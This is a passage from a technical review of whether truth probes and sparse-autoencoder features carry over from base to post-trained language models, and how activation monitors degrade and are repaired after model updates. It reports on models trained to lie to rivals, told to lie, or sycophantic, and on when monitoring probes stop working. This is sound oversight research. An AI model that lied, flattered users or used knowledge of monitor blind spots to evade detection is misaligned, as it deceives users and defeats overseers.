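Pandey offers another explanation for the difference, which is that probes trained on the whole activation pick up features specific to one task, while a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. But according to the appendix, the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 were logistic regressions on the whole residual stream, so this explanation can't account for their success. The difference in labels is a more likely reason.

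Pandey interprets the shared heads as evidence that a sycophantic model registers the user's mistake and agrees anyway. The most striking support comes from Gemma-2-2B, where switching off the 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent and left accuracy on factual statements almost unchanged (69 and 70 per cent). In Qwen3-8B, however, switching off the shared heads made the model less sycophantic. The heads affect how these models respond to a mistaken user, but their role isn't consistent, so we can't infer from it what happens to a truth probe.

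### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe can also fail on a tuned model because its training examples don't distinguish truth from something else. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with the ally and rival game described earlier, this time in models that reinforcement learning has trained to lie to rivals. There are four cases:

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
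|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical, so training a probe on those rows to predict the true bit gives the same weights as training it to predict the expected answer. In the rival rows, the two columns are opposites. If the probe has learned to predict the expected answer, it ranks rival conversations in reverse, and its AUC for truth on them is one minus its AUC for the expected answer.

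This happened almost perfectly in a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival conversations together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUC does not show that training taught the model to hide the truth.

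The mixed training set helps because only one of the two labels fits all four rows. The probe also can't compute the true bit as a weighted sum of the expected answer and who is asking, because the true bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The activations must therefore contain some further information about the true bit. Jayabahu also changed which letters stood for 0 and 1 from one conversation to the next, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the letter the model was about to produce.

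It's less clear how far this result extends beyond the game. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading the bit copied from the prompt. When a model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But in that version of the game, none of the models Jayabahu tested reliably lied to rivals. Steering the fully deceptive Gemma model with the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may contain the information without using it to answer.

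The same ambiguity affects ordinary truth probes if they can detect the answer that the model is about to give, as may have happened in Du and colleagues' tests. Researchers could tell whether such a probe tracks truth or the answer only by testing it on a tuned model that answers falsely. An AUC well below 0.5 would then suggest that the probe still responds to something in the activations. There would be reason to think that post-training had removed the information about truth only if a probe trained on a better-chosen set also failed. Making such a set requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which are hard to get if nobody has yet caught the model doing so.

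### Rotation without any training

A truth direction can rotate much further within one model than in any of the comparisons Tsatsos made between base and tuned models. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a truth direction at every layer as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite. The weights were the same under both instructions, so training can't have caused this rotation.

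The same thing happened when the instruction was to agree with a user who was wrong, and in a spatial task where the model had to swap left and right to describe another person's view. The effect therefore isn't specific to truth. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads in the honest run with their averages from the lying run reproduced much of both the rotation and the false answers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the rotation and the false answers have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

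It's possible that no individual feature rotates at all. Suppose that truth contributes a vector t to the difference between true and false statements, and the model's planned answer contributes a vector a at right angles to it. With an honest instruction the two add up to t + a. With an instruction to lie, the planned answers are reversed and the total is t − a. The cosine between the two totals is

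(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²).

In early layers, where the model hasn't formed an answer yet, a is zero and the cosine is 1. When a is as long as t, the cosine is 0, and when a is three times as long, the cosine is −0.8. The measured direction rotates as it did in the experiment, although t does not change and a probe along t would still work.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) located a similar change in the same Llama model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Between layers 10 and 16, the average features under an instruction to lie diverged sharply from those under an instruction to be truthful. The average features under a neutral instruction were nearly the same as those under the truthful one, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

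They also trained probes that predicted the instructed answer well under all three instructions, and concluded that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie. But Jayabahu's problem applies here too. When the instruction is to lie, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on those prompts alone would be just as accurate if it tracked only the planned answer.

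Measuring the rotation that training causes therefore requires giving the base and tuned models the same prompt, which should be an honest one because models differ in how readily they follow an instruction to lie. When Long and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple statements, the share of its answers that matched the truth fell from 97 to 10 per cent. For a 7B Mistral model, it fell only from 96 to 92 per cent. A base model that ignored the instruction would show little rotation, while its tuned version could show a lot, even if post-training had not changed the truth direction.

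This could also account for some of the gap between base and chat models on sycophantic lies. Every sycophancy prompt contains an expert's opinion, and a chat model may respond to it more strongly than a base model does. These falsehoods would then separate from others only while the chat model processes such a prompt. Applying the base model's frozen probe to the same replies in both models, layer by layer, could help distinguish these explanations. A gap only in the layers where the answer forms would suggest an effect of the model's response to the prompt, while a gap already present when truth first becomes readable would suggest a lasting change in how the model represents this kind of falsehood.

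## Are truth features inherited from the base model or created by post-training?

Tuned models probably inherit most of the features that let a probe separate true from false statements. But post-training also creates some new features, including one that researchers labelled "false information". The evidence for inheritance is stronger for features in general than for truth features, because most studies that compare the internals of base and tuned models look at other properties.

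Successful probe transfer is only indirect evidence of inheritance, because a frozen probe can show that true and false statements still differ along the old direction, but not that the same internal process produces the difference. Suppose the means of true and false statements in the base model are 0.6 apart along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, which gives an AUC of 0.66. Suppose post-training then erases this difference and builds a new truth feature that partly overlaps the old direction, so that the means are 2.4 apart along it. The frozen probe's AUC would rise to 0.96 even though the tuned model did not inherit the base model's truth feature.

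Such an overlap is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Transfer is therefore evidence that the truth feature was inherited from the base model. But a frozen probe can't detect anything at right angles to its direction, so post-training could create other truth features there without changing the probe's score. Researchers look for such features with model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models to identify what they share and what is new in one.

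### Where facts affect the answer

Du and colleagues compared where base and tuned models keep facts, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They used the same kind of statement pairs as in their cross-model patching, such as Paris and Seattle being in France, but kept each swap within one model. They ran each model three times:

1. On the true statement, saving the activation at every layer and token.
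2. On the false statement, again saving every activation.
3. On the false statement once more, swapping in one saved activation from the true statement.

After the third run they recorded log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)], as in the cross-model experiment. They repeated this run for every layer and token and averaged the results over many pairs to map where a statement's content affects the answer. The swaps with a strong effect were at the subject, the object and the last token. The object is the same word in both statements, but its activation can already reflect the city that came before it.

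The table shows how closely each tuned model's map correlates with the map of its base model, across seven datasets.

| Tuned model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1 SFT | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Mistral SFT, six datasets | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| Mistral SFT, negated Spanish words | −0.08 | −0.08 |

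In the exceptional case, the Mistral SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of 78 per cent on false statements before any swap. The answer stayed TRUE after almost any swap, so the map couldn't show where the relevant information was. The result also comes from only 15 pairs of statements.

Some of the high correlation is expected, because parts of the map would be similar in any model that answers correctly. Swapping the last token's activation at the final layer always produces the true statement's answer, because the output after that point doesn't depend on the other tokens. Swapping part of the subject at the first layer is nearly the same as changing the word itself. A correlation between two unrelated models with the same number of layers would show how much of the agreement comes from these constraints, but Du and colleagues don't report one.

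Their processing also hides some differences between the maps. They divide each map's range into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and give the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. This removes differences in weak effects and in overall strength. Even so, single entries in the Llama base and Instruct maps differ by as much as 0.5 on that scale.

Du and colleagues also tested facts from the Tulu 3 post-training data, and the correlations were just as high. But their examples include the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, which the base model surely learned in pretraining, so the test can't show where a model would store a fact it first learned in post-training.

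Two models can use the same places for different content, which may be why patches from tuned models into base models often failed. The maps make it unlikely that post-training moved factual recall to another part of the network, but they don't show whether it changed the features there.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary

To compare features, researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method that Long and colleagues applied to deceptive instructions. Each feature in an SAE is a vector in a large learned dictionary. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder adds up the matching vectors to get an approximation x̂:

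z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features with k = 100. Since only 100 features can be active on any token, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as Python code or mathematical expressions.

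If post-training had replaced the base model's features, an SAE trained on the base model should do badly on the tuned model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this at a middle layer by replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's approximations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The result is a percentage, where 100 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

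In the figures that Tsatsos quotes for Mistral-7B, the base SAE scored 98.85 per cent on the chat model and the chat model's own SAE scored 99.01. These percentages make both SAEs look better than they are, because they are measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which raises the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The two scores correspond to losses of about 1.80 and 1.79. They can still be compared with each other, and the base model's SAE does almost as well as the chat model's own.

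This result has two exceptions. Kissane and colleagues excluded unusually large activations, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly in the other model. These made up less than 1 per cent of the total and came mostly from the start-of-text marker and line breaks. The base SAE also failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base and chat weights differ far more than in other pairs.

Good reconstruction suggests that post-training didn't rebuild the activations wholesale, but it could still have added a few new features, which is all that a new representation of truth would need. The average prediction loss on general text would barely change if the dictionary lacked a feature for false statements. A dictionary with many more vectors than dimensions can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones.

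### The same features in different contexts

Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. Base SAEs left about 7 to 8 per cent more of the variation unexplained in chat models reading chat text than in base models reading ordinary text. Giving the base model chat text accounted for most of that increase, about 5 points, and switching to the chat model added the other 2 or 3.

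They then looked at tokens where the two models' activations differ substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the two models activated quite different features of the base SAE. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two shared between about 18 and 67.

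Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift" and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. The overlap figures may exaggerate the drift. Large dictionaries often contain several similar features, so a small change in an activation can replace one feature in the top 100 with a similar one. The base SAE also misses some of what changed. On the divergent tokens, its squared error on the chat activation was 30 to 70 per cent of the squared difference between the two models' activations, so at the upper end the reconstruction could be missing much of what was new in the chat model.

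Their case study concerns refusal, not truth. In Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features from the base model's dictionary that respond most to harmful prompts in the chat model, and the 64 that respond most in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. A combination of the features on the chat model's list had a cosine of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction. Removing that combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 to about 10 per cent, as effectively as removing the refusal direction. Removing the combination from the base model's list worked much less well. So the chat model's refusals depend on features that were already in the base model's dictionary, but that harmful prompts did not strongly activate in the base model. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared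 length unexplained, and some of that could be new.

The same analysis would be easy to run on true and false statements and would be more informative about truth than the average reconstruction error. If the same features separated true from false statements in both models, a frozen probe would work because the tuned model had inherited those features. If the tuned model used different features from the old dictionary, the probe might work on plain sentences but fail in a conversation.

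*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) examines something closer to truth, which is whether a model knows the person or thing it is reading about. It uses SAEs to find features in a base model that respond to this distinction, and these features also affect whether the chat model refuses to answer a question. Post-training seems to have linked the new behaviour of refusing to a distinction the base model already made. But knowing an entity is different from judging whether a statement about it is true, since a model can read a false statement about a footballer it knows well.

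### Finding features that only the chat model has

An SAE trained on the base model can't contain a feature that exists only in the chat model. Training a second SAE on the chat model and matching the two dictionaries doesn't reliably identify such features either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that were trained on the same layer of the same small model and differed only in their random starting weights. Many features had a close counterpart in the other SAE, but for others the best match was a mostly unrelated feature. An unmatched feature in a chat model's SAE could therefore come from the randomness of SAE training rather than from post-training.

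Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models. A crosscoder reads the base and chat activations for the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths f. Each feature j has two vectors, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out constant offsets, the crosscoder approximates the two activations as

x_base ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ and x_chat ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ.

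If bⱼ and cⱼ are about equally long, both models have the feature. If bⱼ is close to zero and cⱼ is not, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. Early crosscoder studies interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (first titled *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*) that this inference is often wrong. Crosscoders are usually trained with an L1 penalty on each active feature, proportional to the feature's strength and the lengths of its two vectors. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

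One problem is that the crosscoder's penalty can shrink a short vector to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its true vector length in one of the models is a. The crosscoder learns the length s that minimises (a − s)² + λs, which is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a true length of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.8, while a true length of 0.2 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it, with a vector a fifth as long.

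The dictionary can also store one concept twice, as a feature for the base model only and a feature for the chat model only. The penalty is the same for two features with one vector each as for one feature with both vectors, so it doesn't discourage this duplication. Anyone who looked only at the chat feature would wrongly conclude that the base model lacked the concept.

Minder and colleagues introduce a check called Latent Scaling, which measures how strongly each feature is present in each model's activations instead of relying on the learned lengths. In the shrinkage example, it should recover the fifth that the penalty hid. They found that both problems were severe in a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and trained another with a method called BatchTopK. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't shrink short vectors. It limits the number of active features instead, so storing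 a concept twice uses up two places where one would do.

### What does the "false information" feature represent?

With the improved crosscoder, Minder and colleagues still found features specific to the chat model, and they labelled one of them "false information". This is the main evidence against the view that post-training only reuses what it inherits. How much it matters for truth probes depends on what activates the feature. The label would fit a feature that represents falsehood itself, a reaction to someone else's mistake, or misinformation as a topic. The table shows how one could tell these apart.

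| Input to the chat model | Falsehood itself | Reaction to a user's mistake | Misinformation as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain sentence "The tuna is a mammal" | active | inactive | inactive |
| A user asks how tuna, being mammals, feed their young | active | active | inactive |
| A user asks for an accurate history of fake news | inactive | inactive | active |

Post-training seems more likely to have added a reaction to mistakes than a new representation of falsehood. Truth probes already work on base models, so the falsehood of a plain sentence can be read from their activations, and a crosscoder should be able to store it as a shared feature. A feature that prepares a correction is less useful in a base model, which may continue a mistaken question with an answer that accepts the mistake, as many web pages would. An assistant has to detect the mistake and address it. Still, the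 chat model could have both an inherited representation of falsehood and a new one, and only tests like those in the table could rule that out.

A feature can also be new and still depend on an inherited one. Suppose the base model has a coordinate t that is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and post-training adds a coordinate u that is 1 when a user makes a claim in a chat and 0 otherwise. A new feature, max(0, u − t − 1), equals 1 when a user claims something false and 0 otherwise. A crosscoder would correctly show that the base model lacks this feature. But the chat model computes it from the inherited coordinate t, and a frozen probe that uses t works as well as before.

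One could test this by removing the base model's truth direction from the chat model's activations in earlier layers and checking whether the "false information" feature still responds to false claims. If it stopped responding, post-training would have created a new use for an inherited representation. If it still responded, the chat model would have a separate way of detecting falsehood, which a probe from the base model might miss.

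The feature was found in only one pair of small models, so it's also unclear how common such features are. Post-training recipes differ in how much they train a model to correct its users, and a recipe that rewards agreement might create a different feature or none.

### Attention heads within a family

Comparing attention heads is a cruder way to compare a model with its descendant. *The Truth Stays in the Family* scores each head by probe accuracy, but the scores measure faithfulness to a supplied passage or image, not factual truth in general. If fine-tuning had moved this function to other heads, the two models' scores would be only weakly related.

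When both models were given questions from the same dataset, their scores were strongly correlated, at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the datasets differed, the correlations were about 0.51 to 0.64 between Vicuna-7B and two models made from it, but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

These numbers don't compare base models with instruct models. Most of the descendants are multimodal models, made by training a language model to accept images, and Vicuna, the "base" of one family, is a chat model made from Llama 2. The researchers don't report how well scores correlate between a base model and the instruct or chat model made from it.

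Part of the correlation on shared datasets may come from answer length or style rather than truthfulness. In the paper's two examples from HaluEval, the correct answer is a name, "Isla Fisher", and the invented answer is a full sentence. If that pattern is common, a head could score well by responding to length or style, and its descendant would score well for the same reason. The correlations across different datasets are better evidence because those datasets are less likely to share such a shortcut.

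The low correlation with Mistral is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two unrelated models could have equally truthful heads and still show no correlation. The researchers tried to correct for differences between the models by rotating the weights of Vicuna's probes to line up with Mistral's, and the correlation between scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as a sign that unrelated models partly share the property but arrange it differently. On that reading, models in the same family mainly have the arrangement in common.

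Small changes to the weights could explain why that arrangement survives. The average difference between the attention weights of Vicuna and its multimodal descendants was about 0.03, against 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The researchers add that fine-tuning changes early layers most, while the truthful heads are further up. In one model, 16 of the top 20 are in layers 10 to 31, but those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so an even spread would put about 14 there.

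The researchers fitted a new probe for each model, so a head could score high in both without carrying the same truth direction. The scores are therefore better evidence that the instruction-tuned model inherited the heads that carry the information than that it inherited the feature itself.

### How far "shared rather than created" holds

Research on other abilities makes it reasonable to assume by default that truth features are inherited from the base model. Tsatsos summarises two such studies from 2024. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning added a thin layer on top of existing capabilities and did not rebuild them. Prakash and colleagues studied how a model tracks which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components did this after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

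How well this default applies depends on how heavy the training was. Tsatsos notes that distillation is a bigger change than the fine-tuning in those studies. In his models, the cosine similarity between the base and trained models' activations on the same prompt was between 0.79 and 0.96 after distillation, and at least 0.9998 after reinforcement learning alone. Heavy distillation therefore leaves more room for new features of any kind than training that barely moves the activations, but none of the SAE or crosscoder results above come from distilled reasoning models.

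For plain factual statements, inheritance best explains the evidence. A linear probe can read truth from the base model, the base model's truth direction both classifies statements in the tuned model and steers its answers, and most of the base model's feature dictionary still applies after tuning. If post-training had built a separate truth feature, there would be no obvious reason for it to lie so close to the base model's. Creation by post-training is more plausible for falsehoods that arise in conversation, such as a user's mistaken premise or an answer given to please someone, because an assistant has to respond to these in ways that a base model doesn't.

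Even an inherited feature may come from assistant-style text in the pretraining data, as with the refusal directions discussed earlier. Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models lost very little performance on Qwen2.5's chat models, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. Some features that Qwen's chat models inherit from their base models could therefore be ones that post-training would have created in an older model.

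## When does a frozen probe stop working, and can it be repaired?

A frozen probe can become much less accurate after even light further fine-tuning of the model. In most cases studied, the tuned model's activations still encode the property, so a refitted probe works. A correction that needs no labels can often make the old probe work again. Most of this evidence comes from giving assistants extra training rather than from turning base models into assistants, and much of it concerns properties other than truth.

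### Truth probes after training on invented documents

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world that doesn't exist. The documents feature PRISM-4, a fictional AI assistant with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. In "native" training, the researchers trained a released assistant directly on the documents. In "grafting", they trained the base model on them and added the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the assistant:

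θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

They fitted truth probes on the unmodified assistant, using 1,600 plain-text statements about cities, Spanish words, number comparisons and general facts. To check the probes, they trained on three topics and tested on the fourth, which gave an average AUC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Then they applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned copies, on plain text and in three set-ups with different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). The table gives the average AUC over four copies of each kind, one per habit.

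| Model | No system prompt | Generic system prompt | PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Qwen, grafted | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.915 |
| Qwen, native | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Llama, unmodified | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Llama, grafted | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Llama, native | 0.939 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

Native training lowered the frozen probe's AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen and by 0.03 to 0.04 on Llama, compared with the unmodified model under the same prompt. Grafting lowered it about half as much on Qwen and barely at all on Llama. When the researchers then trained the native Qwen copies to conceal their habits, the AUC rose again, to between 0.910 and 0.917.

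The losses were much smaller on plain text. The unmodified models scored 1.000, the grafted copies at least 0.991 on average, and Llama's native copies 0.964. The perfect scores suggest that this test reused the probes' training statements, so it is weak evidence about how they perform on unfamiliar topics.

Testing a frozen probe only on plain text can also miss a serious loss. In one variant, the researchers put a tag at the start of every training document and later applied the learned weight change at 1.5 times its normal strength. On the native Qwen copies made this way, the frozen probe scored 0.994 on plain text but 0.870 with the generic system prompt and 0.797 with the PRISM-4 prompt. The PRISM-4 prompt may bring out what the model learned from the documents.

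Nutter and colleagues also tested the frozen probes on statements that something exists. The subject was real (Marie Curie), fictional (Harry Potter) or an invented name. On Qwen, the AUC for separating real from unreal subjects fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after native training. On Llama, it fell by at most 0.02.

AUC can fall like this even when the probe still works. Native training made Qwen much more likely to treat claims as true, and the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. If the model now represents Harry Potter as real, a working probe should classify that claim as true, and its AUC against the facts should fall.

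But the probe's scores don't follow the model's answers closely. In the answers, belief in real things stayed at about 91 per cent, while belief in made-up things rose from about 6 to 60 per cent. In the probe's scores, belief in real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent, and belief in made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 per cent. This mismatch, together with the losses on unrelated facts, makes it likely that part of the fall on Qwen comes from the probe no longer fitting the model.

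### Safety probes after routine updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran a much larger test on two instruct models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. None of the four probes was a truth probe. They detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information in the text, and XSTest's unsafe prompts (Duan calls this last one "refusal-compliance", though its labels describe the prompt and not the model's reply). The updates were of four kinds:

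- Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. One version also does this to the activations.
- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction, so that the model uses W + BA. B and A are thin matrices. At the rank Duan used, 16, the correction to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has about 115,000 adjustable numbers, against 12.8 million in the matrix itself.
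- Merged LoRA adds the finished correction into W permanently.
- QLoRA trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model.

Duan tested twelve updates: five forms of quantization, three LoRA corrections, merged versions of those three, and one QLoRA safety model. One LoRA correction was trained on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on removing personal information. Each test combined one model, property, update and layer with one of five probes trained on different samples of the data.

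| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, other weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
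| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely harms frozen probes here, probably because its designers aim to keep the model's outputs the same. LoRA and merged LoRA give almost identical results, as expected if the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the model is served.

Whether a frozen probe keeps working depends as much on the property it detects as on the update to the model. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57 per cent of tests for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high stakes and 8 per cent for the XSTest probe. These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the tests for each property involved quantization, which produced only 16 such falls in total. For fine-tuning alone, the share must be between 82 and 86 per cent for personal information and between 8 and 12 per cent for XSTest.

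Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number, for example, is a narrow detail that the model may encode along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions were also trained on text containing personal information, and that training may have changed the representation the probe was reading. It isn't obvious where truth would fall between narrow details like these and broader features.

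A statistical model could partly predict the damage from facts about the probe, the original activations and the planned update. For a kind of update it had never seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup of past averages. The gain was small for an unseen language model (0.67 compared with 0.64), as might be expected with only two models in the study. Such predictions can help someone decide which probes to retest first.

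### Has the signal moved or weakened?

Refitting the probe on the updated model shows why the frozen one got worse. If the refitted probe does as well as the old one used to, the signal has only moved. If it also does badly, the signal has weakened, at least for a linear probe at that layer. A simple measure is the share of the loss that refitting recovers:

recovery = (refitted − frozen) / (original − frozen)

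For example, if a probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and a refitted probe reaches 0.94, refitting has recovered 0.14 of the lost 0.15, or 93 per cent.

In 42 tests where Duan retrained the probe, retraining recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss. This suggests that movement typically caused almost all of it.

Refitting only partly restored a probe's accuracy after reinforcement learning on code. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe on a base model and tested it throughout training that rewarded good code. As in their OLMo-2 tests, the probe predicted which task the prompt had paired with a given name, not whether a statement was true. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage ended at 0.792, recovering 52 per cent of the loss.

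Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing half the loss to movement and half to a weaker signal. A refitted probe shows only what one kind of classifier can learn from a limited number of examples at one layer, and the information may have moved to another layer or become harder to read with a straight boundary. They also report that the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend over 2,400 steps of such training, even though the model's own answers got worse. There is better evidence that the frozen probe became outdated than that the signal weakened.

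Tsatsos found almost no effect in models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. The AUC of the base model's harmful-request probe changed by at most 0.002, and the safety direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999. But he left these models out of his main study because they had barely changed. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's and differed from them by 0.6 to 1.8 per cent of their length. He draws no conclusion from them about reinforcement learning in general. The contrast with the coding run suggests that the name of the training method is a poor predictor of how training will affect a probe.

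Even a small overall change in the activations could affect probes for some properties. If an activation has length 100, a change of 1.8 per cent is 1.8 units, and the two classes might be only 2 units apart along the probe's direction. If every activation shifts by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but if the shifts differ between examples, the classes can overlap more. This didn't happen with the harmful-request probe, but it could happen with a probe that depends on finer differences.

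### Why did base-model probes do so much better?

The losses above are larger than those in tests on developers' own instruct models. In those tests, Du and colleagues' truth probes lost at most 2.29 percentage points of accuracy compared with probes trained on the tuned model, and Tsatsos's harmful-request probes lost at most 0.006 AUC. This is surprising because a developer's entire post-training would seem likely to degrade a probe more than a small LoRA correction. Several differences between the studies could explain the result.

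The property probed explains some of the difference in losses. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, and its median loss was only 0.005. However, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained probes on XSTest in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* and got much larger losses. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 instruct models to refuse harmful requests, using just 256 or 512 examples. Frozen probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the 3B model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7B model, one of the two models Duan used. Since the prompts and the 7B starting model were the same, the difference must come from something else, such as the details of the fine-tuning.

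The strength of the training could be one of those details, but the number of examples is a bad measure of it. On the 7B model, LoRA lowered the probe's performance by 0.081 with 256 examples and by 0.051 with 512. The breadth of the training may matter more, since a developer's post-training covers a wide range of tasks, whereas these updates push the model towards one narrow behaviour.

The choice of layer seems less important. Duan used six fixed layers, including an early one, while Du and colleagues and Tsatsos chose layers that looked suitable for the property they studied. But Tsatsos also tried a difference-of-means probe at every layer of every network, and the largest loss was 0.030.

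The choice of token and prompt format may matter more. Duan read the last token of a chat-format prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and fine-tuning on replies directly changes what the model does at that point. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. The truth probes in Nutter and colleagues' study also held up much better on plain text, which fits this explanation.

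The studies also measure the loss in probe performance differently. Duan counts how many individual tests cross a threshold, while Tsatsos averages over groups of prompts. The coding result is the accuracy of picking the right task from many. The right task has to outscore every other one, so the same disturbance can lower this accuracy more than it lowers a two-way AUC.

These studies change several factors at once, so we can't say which one matters most. A useful experiment would train one truth probe on a base model, then test the frozen probe on the instruct version and again after a narrow LoRA update, keeping the layer, token, prompt and metric the same.

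### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If fine-tuning has mostly moved the signal, one can try to undo the movement without labelling anything. Duan's method works like this:

1. Collect prompts that don't overlap with the test data. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through the old and the new model, and record the activation at the probe's layer and token. This gives pairs (x, x′), with x from the old model and x′ from the new one.
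3. Fit a map A that turns new activations into old ones. For example, one could choose the matrix that minimises Σ‖Ax′ − x‖².
4. For each new input, apply the map first and then the frozen probe, so that the score is w·(Ax′) + b.

The map depends only on the model, the update and the layer, so every probe at that layer can share it.

Duan tested this in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the method repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. For example, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would count, though it regained only a fifth of its loss. Typical results were much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.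 Maps fitted on wrongly paired activations made the probes worse, so the method depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

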